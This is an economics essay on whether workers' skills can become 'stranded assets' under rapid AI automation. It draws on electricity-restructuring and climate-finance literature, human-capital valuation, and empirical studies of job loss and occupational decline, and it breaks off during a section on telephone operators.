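# Stranded Human Capital and Asset Revaluation under Rapid AI Automation

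## What is a stranded asset, and can a skill be one?

A stranded asset loses value unexpectedly, or earlier than its owner planned, beyond its normal depreciation. Standard examples from the energy industry are a coal-fired power station that shuts decades ahead of schedule and an oil field whose oil will never be burned. Regulators, economists and climate researchers developed the idea for such assets. A much smaller group of writers has applied it to people, reasoning that a worker's skills also take years and money to acquire and pay off slowly. Artificial intelligence gives this extension some urgency because it can now do part of the work of programmers, lawyers and financial staff, most of whom chose their training before it could. Whether a skill can be stranded in the same sense as a power station depends on what the term measures, and its meaning took shape in an argument about American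 electricity prices.

### From stranded costs to stranded assets

Traditionally, a US electric utility had a monopoly in its area, and state regulators set its prices high enough to cover its costs and earn it a reasonable return. In the 1990s federal and state governments began to open the business to competition. Prices would probably fall, and a utility that had built a nuclear plant expecting captive customers to pay for it might not recover all its money. This shortfall became known as "stranded costs". Cohen (1998), in *Electric Utilities*, a primer for the US Congressional Budget Office, defined them as the decline in the value of generating assets due to restructuring. Estimates for the whole country ranged from $10 billion to $500 billion, with most between $100 billion and $200 billion. An old plant that customers had already paid off could earn more in an open market than under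 regulation, and Cohen counted such gains as negative stranded costs, which reduced the total.

The main federal response was the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Promoting Wholesale Competition Through Open Access Non-Discriminatory Transmission Services by Public Utilities* (1996), usually known as Order No. 888. It required utilities to open their transmission lines to rivals on equal terms and let them seek recovery of "legitimate, prudent and verifiable stranded costs". Recovery beyond the terms of a contract applied only to certain wholesale contracts signed by 11 July 1994, and a utility that claimed revenue from after a contract's expiry had to show that it had reasonably expected to keep serving that customer. The size of the loss therefore depended on what the owner could reasonably have expected, as well as on what happened in the market.

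Climate researchers took up the term "stranded assets" in the 2010s, though the argument behind it was older. Caldecott's *Introduction to Special Issue*, an editorial for a finance journal's issue on stranded assets, traces it to a 1989 book by Krause and colleagues, who wrote that tight carbon budgets would greatly reduce the long-term value of fossil fuels. The argument got little attention until Leaton's *Unburnable Carbon* (2011), a report for the think tank Carbon Tracker. The report calculated that, to keep the chance of warming above 2°C down to 20%, the world could emit 886 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2000 and 2050, of which 565 billion remained by 2011. Burning the proven reserves of all companies and governments would emit 2,795 billion tonnes, so up to 80% of those reserves could not be burned unabated. Investors nevertheless continued to hold shares in the companies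 that owned them.

Mark Carney, then Governor of the Bank of England, brought the idea to financial regulators in *Breaking the tragedy of the horizon* (Carney, 2015), a speech to insurers at Lloyd's of London. He named three ways climate change could threaten the financial system. Physical risk comes from floods and storms, liability risk from claims for compensation, and transition risk from the adjustment to a lower-carbon economy, as changes in policy or technology prompt investors to reassess what assets are worth. The title refers to the worst costs of climate change lying beyond the planning horizons of central banks, which look about two years ahead when they set interest rates and about a decade ahead when they guard financial stability.

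By then several professions had their own definitions. Accountants spoke of impairment, regulators of stranded costs and investors of financial loss, and Caldecott thought the variety made it hard for them to talk to one another. To cover all of these, he and his co-authors defined stranded assets in 2013 as assets that have suffered from "unanticipated or premature write-downs, devaluations, or conversion to liabilities". This is now the usual definition. It doesn't mention carbon and covers losses from any cause, including a new technology.

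### A coal plant at half its life

Suppose a company builds a coal plant for $2 billion, plans to run it for forty years, and spreads the cost evenly at $50 million a year. After twenty years the plant's book value is $1 billion. This planned fall in value is depreciation. If the plant then closes, the remaining $1 billion is stranded, less whatever the site, grid connection and scrap sell for. If the company had planned on a twenty-year life from the start, it would have written off $100 million a year, and closing the plant on the same day would have left no stranded value.

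A plant can also become stranded without closing. One of the methods Cohen describes compares the owner's unrecovered cost with the present value of the plant's future net earnings. If cheap gas cuts those earnings until our plant is worth $600 million, the owner will keep it running because its revenue still covers fuel and upkeep, but will not recover the remaining $400 million.

A loss is early only relative to an expected lifetime. The International Energy Agency, in a definition that Caldecott quotes, uses the economic life that the investor assumed when deciding to invest, which for a power station is a written figure.

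### The value of a skill

Human capital is a person's counterpart to an asset. It consists of the skills and experience they can earn from, and it is worth the present value of their expected future earnings.

$$H = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{w(t)}{(1+r)^t}$$

Here *H* is the value today, *t* counts the years from now, *T* is the number of working years left, *w(t)* is what the person expects to earn in year *t*, and *r* is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which later earnings are marked down. At a discount rate of 4%, a 45-year-old who expects to earn $80,000 a year for twenty more years has human capital of about $1.09 million. At 55, with ten years left on the same pay, she has about $650,000. Her human capital falls because she has fewer working years left, just as the coal plant lost value as it aged. Stranded human capital is the additional loss when demand for a skill falls earlier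 or faster than its holder could have planned for.

Since *w(t)* is an expectation, bad news can lower *H* even if this month's pay doesn't change. The formula also counts everything the person will earn, including what she could make in another occupation. If her occupation disappeared, she would lose only the difference between what she expected to earn and what she could earn in the next-best career open to her.

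### Exposure, displacement and transition risk

Most research on AI and jobs starts from exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could perform or speed up. People often confuse exposure with displacement, the loss of a job or of tasks because a machine or another worker now does the work. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), a formal model of when an organisation will hand a task to an AI system, warns that the exposure of some highly skilled occupations does not show that the people in them will be replaced.

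Neither measure is enough to tell what happens to the value of a skill. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, compare accounting clerks with inventory clerks, two occupations whose routine tasks computers took over. Inventory clerking became easier to enter and paid less. The accounting work that remained required more expertise, so fewer people could do it and it paid better. An inventory clerk who stayed employed throughout may therefore have lost human capital, much as a plant can become stranded while still running. An accounting clerk who kept her job probably gained some.

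Transition risk, a broader concept, is the risk of loss from the economy's move to a new technology or policy regime. People in climate finance mostly worry about policy, such as a carbon tax or a ban, but Barnett (2024), in *A Run on Fossil Fuel?*, models both a policy shock and an abrupt advance in clean technology. Fossil fuel firms lose value either way, but producers who expect a tax hold back production to postpone it, while those who expect a new technology sell as much as they can while there is still a market. AI looks more like the second case. By analogy, workers who expect their skill to lose value would want to sell more of it now. But their hours are limited, and if a whole occupation tried to work more, its wage would presumably fall sooner.

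The pace of the change matters as much as its size. An orderly transition is slow and predictable enough for plans to adjust, while a disorderly one is late, sudden or both. Carney thought the danger to the financial system is smallest when the transition begins early and follows a predictable path, because prices then move in steps instead of all at once. An orderly transition can still strand capital, however. *Capital Adjustment Costs and Stranded Assets in an Optimal Energy Transition* (2025) finds that even the path a planner would choose for cutting emissions, with society's long-run welfare in mind, generally strands some capital, about 1.5% of GDP in its main calculation.

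### How a skill differs from a power plant

A skill meets the definition of an asset that can be stranded because it is costly to acquire, yields returns over decades, and can lose value earlier than expected. It differs from other assets almost entirely in what its owner can do about a loss.

| | Coal plant | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Can the owner sell it? | Yes, to another operator | No. A worker can sell hours of work but not the skill itself |
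| Can the owner pledge it as collateral? | Yes. A lender can seize it and resell it | No. A lender may count on future pay but cannot repossess training |
| Can the owner diversify? | Yes. Shareholders can own pieces of many companies | Barely. Most people have one occupation at a time |
| Can the owner redeploy it? | The site and grid connection often, the boiler seldom | In part, and it varies enormously by skill, age and place |
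| Does a market price it? | Yes, through plant sales and share prices | Only a year at a time, as a wage |
| Can the owner write it off in accounts? | Yes, as an impairment | No. Households keep no such accounts |

In the 1990s, California and Massachusetts required utilities to sell generating plants and based their estimates of stranded costs partly on the sale prices. The Goldwater Institute, an Arizona think tank, proposed splitting a utility's shares in two, one ordinary voting share and one that carried only the right to compensation for stranded costs, so that investors could trade that right separately. No state had adopted the proposal by 1998. Careers have no comparable market. A translator can look up what translators earn this year, but not a market price for her earnings over the next twenty years, so she can lose much of *H* without any published figure changing.

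The sharpest difference between a stranded asset and a stranded skill is that a company can write off the asset, while a worker cannot write off the skill. *Transition risk*, a draft textbook chapter that Dessler posted in April 2026, reports that BP wrote down its assets by $17.5 billion in 2020 and Shell by $22 billion. The losses were painful, but the companies carried on, and shareholders who also owned other things had some cushion. The chapter compares them with a mechanic who has thirty years' experience of petrol engines, which electric cars do not have. The mechanic still has a mortgage to pay after that experience loses its value.

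Redeployability, the share of value that survives a move to the next-best use, is the one property on which a skill may do better than a power station. For a power station, that share is often little more than the value of the land. One buyer of an oil-fired generator in Massachusetts, for instance, planned to mothball it and build a gas plant on the site. Workers, by contrast, can retrain; Stone (2018), in *From stranded workers to enabled workers*, describes oil-sands workers in Alberta who set up their own scheme to retrain for renewable energy after the oil price fell in 2015, and she points out that clean power also needs electricians, welders and engineers. Mercure, Chester and colleagues (2021), however, object in *Stranded human and produced capital in a net-zero transition* that economic models often assume workers can change occupations easily, when retraining a workforce can be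 slow and expensive and people are attached to places and ways of working. It is less clear whether AI leaves as much room to move into related work as the energy transition does, because a welder who goes from oil rigs to wind farms is still welding. If AI takes over the core of a skill in both the original occupation and its neighbours at the same time, the next-best use may lose value along with the first.

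### Have skills not always become obsolete?

Yes, they have, and this is the obvious objection to the whole exercise. Caldecott concedes the general point. Asset stranding, he writes, "occurs regularly as part and parcel of economic development", and he connects it to the economist Joseph Schumpeter's "creative destruction", in which new industries grow by ruining old ones. Mechanised cotton mills in England eclipsed India's cottage textile industry. Railways replaced canals. He names human capital among the things that each of these technological revolutions stranded. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) add a reason for calm about the past: for centuries after the Industrial Revolution automation did not hold back wages or employment overall, because other new technologies kept creating a role for human labour. (They were less calm about AI, and thought the outcome would depend on policy.)

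Most obsolescence does not count as stranding. A programmer expects to learn new languages every few years, and the pay and training in that trade already allow for it. This expected loss is the skill's equivalent of the $50 million a year. Only the unexpected or premature part of the loss is stranded. The reassurance from history concerns total wages and employment, and the growth of railway jobs did not make up for the losses of a weaver whose trade collapsed.

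I find the reply convincing as a definition, but it is hard to apply. Unlike the coal plant, which had a forty-year schedule from its first day, a skill has no schedule, so somebody has to estimate how long a paralegal who qualified in 2015 could reasonably have expected the training to pay. A sceptic can always answer that she should have expected less. Utilities faced the same argument during the long dispute over whether their owners deserved compensation. Their opponents said, among other things, that the companies should have prepared for restructuring because it had been coming for a long time. The estimate must also depend on the date of training. Someone who enters an exposed occupation today has a warning that the 2015 entrant never had, so the same fall in pay would strand less of the newcomer's human capital.

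### Who has applied the term to workers

Workers appeared early in the electricity debate, but as an expense to their employers. Cohen lists early retirement and job training among the costs for which utilities wanted compensation, remarks that these were "not really stranded costs", and notes that six states let utilities recover them anyway. The sums were small next to the losses on plants and contracts, and nobody was adding up what the employees themselves had lost.

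Climate researchers extended the term to workers. The London School of Economics and a group at Harvard set up a project on investors and the "just transition", the principle that workers and regions harmed by a structural change should help plan it and be supported through it. Trellis' *We should worry as much about 'stranded workers' as stranded assets* reports that the project aimed to avoid "stranded workers" and "stranded communities" as well as stranded assets. These phrases had moral and political force, but no numbers were attached to them until Mercure and colleagues estimated that human capital made up 77% of all the world's capital in 2020, with an average working life of 38 years. They found it surprising that discussions of stranded assets had largely left it out. In the published version, Chester, Lynch and colleagues (2024) estimate that human capital makes up around three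 quarters of the value at risk if the shift away from carbon-intensive investment comes late.

Much less has been written about stranded human capital in the case of AI. An essay in State of the Planet (2026), Columbia University's climate news site, compares the AI build-out with the green transition and treats worker displacement as a major risk of both, but it draws an analogy without a formal model. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) is the closest formal work, though it does not use the term. It models how much another year of experience adds to a worker's wage once AI arrives. In the model, AI can raise the value of tacit knowledge, the judgment that comes with practice and carries over to new ways of working, but it lowers the value of routines tied to how the job was done before AI. Because people learn fastest early in their careers, AI can raise the return to another year of experience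 for young workers and lower it for older ones. When it does, the effect changes from positive to negative at a single level of experience. This is a theory of obsolescence, and a theory of stranding would also have to include what workers expected when they entered the occupation.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a re-pricing of work. Once a firm can measure a role's inputs and outputs and check the results cheaply, competition drives pay for that work down to "the marginal cost of capital and energy", or the cost of running the machine. Experts are safer while their work is hard to check. But the paper adds a complication that does not arise with power stations. When experts check what AI produces, their corrections become training data, so the most valuable use of their skill gradually helps to automate it.

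## How much value could a skill lose, and how is the loss measured?

Suppose a 45-year-old worker earns $60,000 a year, expects the same pay for twenty more years and discounts later earnings at 3%. Her human capital is about $893,000. If AI suddenly and permanently cuts the going rate for her work by a quarter, and she can find nothing that pays better, she loses about $223,000 of it. Any estimate of stranded human capital has to make the same year-by-year comparison between the pay a worker could reasonably have expected and the pay she gets.

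If the cut comes after five years instead of today, the 45-year-old loses about $154,000, which is $69,000 less, because she keeps five years of full pay and the earnings she does lose are further off. A 30-year-old on the same salary would also lose about $69,000 if her pay fell by a quarter today and recovered fully after five years. That is about 5% of her human capital, because her remaining 35 years of earnings are worth about $1.29 million. A permanent cut starting today would reduce the 45-year-old's human capital by 25%.

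The estimated loss also depends on choices an analyst makes before looking at any wage data. At a discount rate of 1.5%, the sudden cut would cost the older worker about $258,000, and at 6% about $172,000. If she had already expected her pay to fall by 10%, only the other 15 percentage points were unexpected, and the stranded part is about $134,000. If she could move to a job that pays $54,000, she would lose about $89,000, no matter how far below that pay in her old occupation fell.

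### Adding up the world's careers

Only one study appears to have estimated stranded human capital for a whole economy, and it concerns climate policy. Chester, Lynch, Mercure and Jarvis published it as an article in 2024, and Chester (2025) reprints it in a doctoral thesis, *Timescales and Investment Dynamics in the Economy (TIDE)*. They asked how much capital would have to leave the carbon-dependent economy ahead of schedule for the world to reach net-zero emissions in 2050. They counted both human capital and produced capital, which means buildings, machinery and other durable equipment. The article puts human capital at 67% of the world's capital, down from 77% in the 2021 preprint.

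They first estimated how much human capital there was to lose. Their data cover 56 sectors in 43 countries, which produce about 85% of world output. They took each country's total human capital from the World Bank and divided it among the sectors in proportion to what each sector pays its workers. They estimated career lengths from International Labour Organization figures on how many people of each age are in the workforce. Some of the inputs are crude. For lack of better data, for example, they assumed that pay varies with age everywhere as it does in the United States.

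Then they let this stock age on a computer. From a start date, either 2020 or 2030, all new investment goes into a separate economy that emits nothing, and the old economy takes on no new machines or recruits. Each year some equipment wears out and some workers retire on schedule. The output of what remains in each sector is

$$y_i = A_i K_i$$

where *K* is the human and produced capital left in sector *i*, and *A* is the output that each dollar of that capital yields. Multiplying output by the sector's carbon intensity, its emissions per dollar of output, gives its emissions for the year. If the total for all sectors lies above a straight line that falls to zero in 2050, the researchers retire more capital until emissions are back on the line. They start with the capital that has the highest carbon intensity and the least working life left. Value at risk is the sum of everything they had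 to retire early, discounted back to the start date at 1.5% a year for human capital and 6% for produced capital.

They ran each scenario a thousand times with slightly different starting values, to allow for errors in the data. The results, in trillions of dollars, are 95% ranges:

| Carbon-intensive investment ends in | Human capital at risk | Produced capital at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
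| 2020 | 0 to 69 | 0 to 48 | 0 to 117 |
| 2030 | 45 to 399 | 18 to 158 | 63 to 557 |

In the 2030 case, up to 37% of the capital that the researchers expect the world to have by then is at risk. Human capital makes up about 72% of that loss, compared with 59% in the 2020 case. With this later start, up to $394,000 per inhabitant is at risk in the United States, compared with a world average of up to $71,000.

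A ten-year delay therefore raises the upper figure almost fivefold. The carbon-dependent economy keeps hiring and building during the delay, and then has twenty years to wind down instead of thirty, while the average career lasts 38 years. Natural turnover, the rate at which people retire or leave without being forced, similarly limits how fast occupations that AI might replace can shrink without forcing people out.

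Mercure and colleagues defined "value at risk" differently in their 2021 preprint than in the published article, so the two sets of figures are not comparable. In the preprint, they weighted each asset retired early by how much of its planned life was left, reasoning that an investor whose asset is near the end of its life has already got back most of what she expected. For a transition that began in 2020, they found early retirements worth $312 trillion to $476 trillion but a value at risk of only $37 trillion to $55 trillion. The weighting suits a machine valued at what it cost, but for people it arguably counts age twice, since human capital already shrinks as workers near retirement. The published article drops the weighting and uses discounting alone.

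### Why $557 trillion is a ceiling

Chester and his co-authors call their figure an absolute maximum, mainly because they assume that nothing and nobody adapts. An operator who leaves an oil refinery in 2040 counts as losing everything he would have earned until retirement, even if he starts at a battery factory the following month. In effect, they set redeployability at zero, and by that rule the 45-year-old whose pay fell by a quarter would have lost $893,000, not $223,000. They had no good way to estimate how many people would retrain or move, so they deliberately measured the full amount at risk.

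The rule about emissions makes the figure larger still. It allows the old economy no emissions in 2050, and every sector emits something, so all of the old economy's human capital is counted as lost by then. In the preprint's sector table, health and social work holds $79 trillion of human capital in 2020, $36 trillion in 2040 and none in 2050. But a nurse does not lose her skill when her hospital replaces a gas boiler. The researchers expect such sectors to continue with clean equipment. The preprint's totals measure how much of the economy has to change, which is much more than people will lose.

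The headline numbers are also the upper ends of wide ranges. With a 2020 start, the lower end is zero, so on some plausible readings of the data, natural turnover would have been enough without anyone having to leave early.

The true loss could be higher than the estimate, though, for two reasons. First, the researchers retire capital in the order that keeps the total loss down, and a real transition is unlikely to be so orderly. Second, workers in the simulation either keep their full value or leave. The inventory clerks instead stayed on at lower pay, which may prove to be a common way for AI to reduce the value of a skill.

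A researcher could make the same estimate for AI by replacing carbon intensity with exposure to AI and the emissions line with a forecast of adoption. This is only an analogy, and the forecast would be its weak part, because governments have chosen 2050 as the date for net zero but no one has set a date by which machines will do a given share of legal work. The problem with the nurse would also arise, because almost every occupation has some exposure, and a method that wrote off whole careers on that basis would produce a huge loss estimate with little meaning.

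### Which skills keep their value

A better estimate would need to account for what happens to workers who stay and to workers who move. For those who stay, much depends on which of their tasks are automated. In their expertise framework, Autor and Thompson treat a job as a bundle of tasks, some that need long training and others that most workers can do. When automation removes the simple tasks, the remaining job is harder, so fewer people qualify for it and they earn more. When it removes the expert tasks, many more people can do the job, and their competition lowers pay. Employment tends to move in the opposite direction from pay, whereas in the older view of automation, in which machines reduce the demand for labour, the two fall together.

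Two clerical jobs show how much automation can change an occupation's wages and employment. Over about four decades, accounting clerks' wages rose by 39% and their number fell by 32%, as software took over filing and basic arithmetic and left them the difficult reconciliations. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13% over the same period and their number grew by 175%, as scanners and inventory systems took over tracking and price calculations, the skilled part of the job, and left the counting and stocking.

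To see whether the pattern held more widely, Autor and Thompson followed 303 American occupations from 1980 to 2018. They measured expertise by vocabulary, treating tasks described in rare, specialised words as needing expert knowledge and tasks described in common words as needing generic skills. Occupations that scored one standard deviation higher (a measure of the typical spread between occupations) paid 16% to 31% more, even after allowing for education. When an occupation's own score rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18%, and a falling score went with a proportional fall in pay. An 18% cut would cost the 45-year-old about $161,000 if it came at once. In their data such changes built up over decades, so most workers would have lost less.

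These are averages for occupations, and an occupation's average can rise while some of its members do badly. The accounting clerks of 2018 were mostly different people from those of 1980, and a clerk who could not do the harder work that remained may have left for a worse job, at which point her loss dropped out of the average. Autor and Thompson make the related point that the workers who gain from new kinds of work are seldom the ones whose expertise has just become obsolete. For example, few factory workers displaced by machines became programmers.

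The framework also makes an exposure score a risky measure of lost value. Proofreading is a minor chore for a professor but a core skill for an editorial assistant, so software that proofreads well could raise the value of the professor's remaining work and lower the value of the assistant's. The effect of automation can even reverse within a single occupation. Amazon's inventory systems made warehouse work simpler and opened it to more people. The company now hopes to replace more than half a million warehouse jobs with robots, which could leave a smaller number of more technical, better-paid jobs.

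How much workers lose when they change occupation depends on how much of their skill they can still use. Gathmann and Schönberg (2010), in *How general is human capital?*, argued that much of what people learn at work is specific to tasks rather than to a particular job. Someone who has negotiated with suppliers for ten years, for example, can also negotiate in another occupation. Using data on the tasks in different occupations, they found that skills were more portable than economists had thought, and that this task-specific human capital accounted for up to 52% of individual wage growth. People who changed occupation tended to move to one with similar tasks, and the longer they had worked, the more similar the tasks were.

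This mostly helped workers affected by previous technologies, since a worker whose occupation shrank could take part of her human capital to a neighbouring one. If AI takes over the same task in neighbouring occupations too, experienced workers are most at risk, because they usually move to similar occupations and would face the same automation there. In a 2008 draft, Gathmann and Schönberg reported that task-specific skills mattered particularly for the wage growth of university graduates. Graduates do many of the tasks that current AI systems do well.

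Dawson, Williams and Rizoiu (2020), in *Skill-driven Recommendations for Job Transition Pathways*, measured the distance between occupations using eight million Australian job advertisements from 2012 to 2020. They treated two skills as close if employers often asked for both in the same advertisement, and two occupations as close if their most important skills were close. They then added facts such as pay and required education, and trained a program to distinguish 2,999 real changes of occupation from the same number of invented ones. It was right 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The added facts mattered because moving between two occupations can be easier in one direction than the other. A surgeon could presumably learn to sell surgical instruments sooner than a salesman could learn to operate. So an occupation may be close to many others and still offer its members few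 moves that pay as well. The program predicts which moves people make, but a measure of redeployability would also have to include how much pay people lose by moving.

### What people lose when a firm sheds workers

Labour economists have measured that cost directly by following people's earnings for years after they lose a job. The standard reference is Davis and von Wachter's *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), which uses American Social Security records from 1974 to 2008. Its main sample consists of men aged 50 or younger who had worked for the same employer for at least three years, at a firm with at least 50 employees. The paper counts a man as displaced if he left in a year when the firm had a mass layoff, defined as losing at least 30% of its workforce over two years and not soon recovering. It compares his earnings, up to twenty years later, with those of similar men who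 stayed in their jobs. The comparison allows for each man's earnings history, which helps separate the effect of losing a job from existing differences between workers.

In the first year, men who lost their jobs in a recession earned 39% less than they otherwise would have, and men who lost them in an expansion earned 25% less. Ten to twenty years later, the loss was still 15% to 20% for the recession group and about 10% for the expansion group. At a discount rate of 5%, the average loss over twenty years was 12% of the present value of future earnings. Men laid off when national unemployment was below 6% lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old pay, and those laid off when it was above 8% lost 2.8 years' worth.

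Time spent looking for work explains only a small part of these losses. When Davis and von Wachter tried to reproduce them with the leading economic models of job search, even the best model produced less than a quarter of what the data showed. A later paper, *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions*, gives measured losses of 11.0% in expansions and 18.6% in recessions, against 2.4% and 2.7% in the best of the earlier models. Most people who lose a job find another, and Davis and von Wachter conclude that most of the loss comes from lower wages or shorter hours afterwards.

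Not all of that loss comes from stranded skill. A man who leaves a large firm after many years may also lose seniority or a wage that was generous for the area, and demand for his skills may be as strong as ever. A mass layoff does, however, catch people by surprise, as the definition of stranding requires. The 12% is therefore best read as the effect of losing a job suddenly, an unknown part of which comes from skills becoming obsolete.

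### What people lose when an occupation declines

Edin, Evans and colleagues came closer to the question of skills in *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (2022) by studying occupations instead of firms. They used US government handbooks that describe occupations and forecast their prospects to identify those in which American employment had fallen by at least a quarter since the mid-1980s. They then used Sweden's detailed records on its whole population to compare people who worked in those occupations in 1985 with people of the same age, sex, education, income and region who worked in others.

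By 2013 the first group had earned about 5% less in total. When the researchers narrowed the comparison to similar occupations and industries, the gap was about 2%. Even these figures may overstate the absolute loss, because the technologies that shrank some occupations probably raised pay in others, including the comparison group's. Unemployment accounted for about a third of the lost working time, and retraining for a little under a tenth.

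The old handbooks also contained forecasts, so the researchers could allow for the decline that people might have seen coming in the 1980s. Few other studies of earnings losses separate the stranded part of a decline from the part that people could have expected. Official forecasts are probably the most practical substitute for the written schedule that a skill lacks.

Losses were largest, at 8% to 11%, for workers who in 1985 were in the lowest-paid third of their occupation. A simple economic model would predict the opposite. Edin and colleagues give the example of typists who can become cashiers when demand for typists falls. The best typists should lose the most, because few of them are also the best cashiers and they earn far more than they would in the new job. The worst typists have little to lose. The model fits the data better if changing occupation is itself costly, especially for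 people with the least ability in the new occupation, who may take longer to find a job.

### Why the two estimates differ

Losses of 12% and of 2% to 5% look hard to reconcile, but the two studies count different people. Davis and von Wachter include only men who lost their jobs. Edin and colleagues include everyone who started in a declining occupation, and many of them never lost a job at all. If one worker in four lost 12% and the others nothing, the average would be 3%. (This is arithmetic and not a finding, but it shows that both estimates could be right.)

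A mass layoff also happens faster, within a couple of years, while an occupation can take decades to shrink. Edin and colleagues point out that employers can often manage a slow decline by hiring fewer people and letting older workers retire, while others change jobs without a spell of unemployment. Many of the Swedish workers did leave, which probably helped those who stayed by reducing competition for the remaining work. A mass layoff also tends to damage the local economy, so people compete with their former colleagues for fewer jobs, whereas an occupation's decline usually spreads over many towns.

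Some of the gap may come from the method. Davis and von Wachter compare the displaced men with men who kept their jobs for at least three years, an unusually secure group, which probably makes the loss look somewhat larger. Sweden's strong unions and heavy public spending on retraining could explain some of the gap too, but not all of it, because the team that studied Sweden found similarly modest average losses in less precise American data.

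The better estimate for AI depends mostly on how quickly firms adopt it and reduce their staff. If they adopt it slowly and shrink by hiring less, something like the Swedish estimate seems reasonable for people already in work. If they cut whole departments within a year or two, the layoff estimate is closer.

### Workers who lost their jobs to technology

A third estimate covers people who lost a job in an occupation that technology was shrinking. Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels, economists at the bank Goldman Sachs, published it in April 2026 with AI in mind, though their evidence goes back to 1980. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in the Fortune article *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects* that they used government surveys that had followed more than 20,000 Americans through their careers, and that they identified the occupations that lost the most employment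 to technology in each decade.

Over the ten years after the job loss, these workers' real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who had never lost a job, and 5 points less than those of people who had lost other kinds of job. The second comparison is more useful for measuring stranding because anyone who loses a job has to search for a new one and loses seniority. The extra 5 points are therefore a rough measure of the earnings growth lost when technology makes a skill less valuable. On this evidence, the occupation accounts for about half the total shortfall.

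HR Grapevine (2026) quotes Mei as writing that workers from disrupted occupations took about a month longer to find a new job and earned over 3% less in it, while those from more stable occupations lost almost nothing. Lichtenberg attributes this mainly to workers moving down into more routine jobs that need less analysis and less dealing with others, because technology had eroded the market value of what they knew. Recessions widened the gap in time out of work between workers from disrupted occupations and other displaced workers by about three weeks. The losses also varied with age and education, and younger workers recovered better.

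The three studies imply the following rough losses for the 45-year-old on $60,000. The Goldman row assumes that her pay falls behind steadily until the gap reaches 10% in the tenth year, and that the gap stays at 10% after that.

| Event | Measured loss | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation shrinks, average worker (Edin and colleagues) | 2% to 5% of earnings | $18,000 to $45,000 |
| Occupation shrinks, lowest-paid third (Edin and colleagues) | 8% to 11% of earnings | $71,000 to $98,000 |
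| Job loss in an occupation that technology disrupts (Lichtenberg) | Pay growth 10 points lower over ten years | $65,000 |
| Mass layoff, unemployment below 6% (Davis and von Wachter) | 1.4 years' pay | $84,000 |
| Mass layoff, unemployment above 8% (Davis and von Wachter) | 2.8 years' pay | $168,000 |

The studies use different periods and discount rates, so only the rough order of the rows is meaningful. All of the losses are well below the $223,000 that she would lose from a sudden and permanent cut of a quarter, so that case is severe by historical standards. But all of the evidence comes from decades when technology disrupted some occupations while most others kept their value, and people who lost one kind of work could usually find another that paid for much of their skill. The last row is perhaps the closest comparison in the data to a technology that affects many occupations at once,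 because those men lost their jobs when few employers of any kind were hiring.

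## How fast could the revaluation happen?

An occupation can shrink without cutting anyone's career short if it shrinks no faster than people would leave it anyway. How much human capital AI strands therefore depends on whether demand for a skill falls faster than the people who have it retire or move to other work.

### What retirement can absorb

Suppose that everyone in an occupation works from 25 to 65 and that the occupation has equal numbers of people of every age. One worker in forty then retires each year. If employers stop hiring altogether, the occupation shrinks by 2.5% of its original size annually. Now suppose AI halves the demand for the work in five years. Retirement takes care of 12.5 points of the 50, and the other 37.5% of the original workforce has to move in mid-career. In general,

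$$F = D - \frac{T}{L}$$

where *F* is the share who must move, *D* is the fall in demand, *T* is the number of years it takes and *L* is the length of a career. If the result is negative, nobody has to move.

| Fall in demand | Over 5 years | Over 10 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12.5% must move | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 37.5% | 25% | 0 |
| 80% | 67.5% | 55% | 30% |

If an occupation's employment halves over ten years instead of five, an eighth of its workforce is saved from losing their jobs, and if it halves over twenty years, no one has to be laid off. These figures assume that workers' ages are evenly spread, which is a simplification. An occupation that has grown quickly in recent decades has few workers near retirement, so retirements can offset fewer job cuts than the table shows, while in an ageing occupation they can offset more.

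The cost also depends on which workers make up the 37.5%. If employers let the oldest go first, those who leave will have an average of about 7.5 working years left at the end of the five years. If they let the youngest go first, the average is 27.5 years, though younger workers can retrain more easily. Chester and colleagues' simulation uses the cheaper order, oldest first, but employers have no reason to do the same.

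A hiring freeze moves part of the burden onto people who have not yet entered the occupation. By the usual definition, most of them have no stranded human capital, because they have lost an opportunity rather than the value of skills they already had. A law student in her final year is an intermediate case, because she has completed most of her training but has not started to practice.

### People who leave anyway

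Few people spend forty years in one occupation, so the retirement rate understates natural turnover. If 13% of workers left an occupation each year, including retirees, and were not replaced, its workforce would halve in five years without any dismissals.

Telephone operators are a useful test case because their employer kept records and their job later disappeared. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) cites internal memos from AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, that describe turnover of up to 40% a year. At that rate, the workforce would halve in about sixteen months if no one who left were replaced.

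But a turnover rate like this exaggerates how quickly established workers leave. If 40% of operators had left at random every year, fewer than one in a hundred would have remained after a decade. Feigenbaum and Gross followed individual women from one census to the next, and in cities that kept manual exchanges, about 24% of the operators were still operators ten years later. Among those who were over 25 at the start, the share was about 40%. Much of the turnover presumably came from recruits who stayed a year or two, while a core of women made a career of the job.

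| Who leaves | Rate per year | Still there after five years | Must move if demand halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement only | 2.5% of the original number | 87.5% | 37.5% |
| Operators over 25 | about 9% | 63% | 13% |
| All operators | about 13% | 49% | none |
| Operators at the highest turnover in the memos | 40% | 8% | none |

The middle two rates are based on the ten-year figures and assume a steady pace. They are probably too high for most occupations today, because many of these women gave up paid work altogether as they grew older. Exits would also slow during a hiring freeze, since young workers leave most readily and a freeze stops new ones from arriving. People usually quit when they have something to go to, so if AI also reduced demand in neighbouring occupations, fewer would leave just when employers wanted more of them to.

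### Telephone operators, 1917 to 1978

In 1920 about 4% of young, white, American-born women with jobs were telephone operators, who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Inventors had refined an automatic system with a rotary dial in the early 1890s. AT&T began experimenting with it in 1902 but found it worse than operators on cost and performance. The company's engineers didn't begin to recommend it until 1917, and then only for large cities with several exchanges. By 1930, 32% of the company's telephones had dials, and by 1940, 60% did. The last exchange changed over in 1978.

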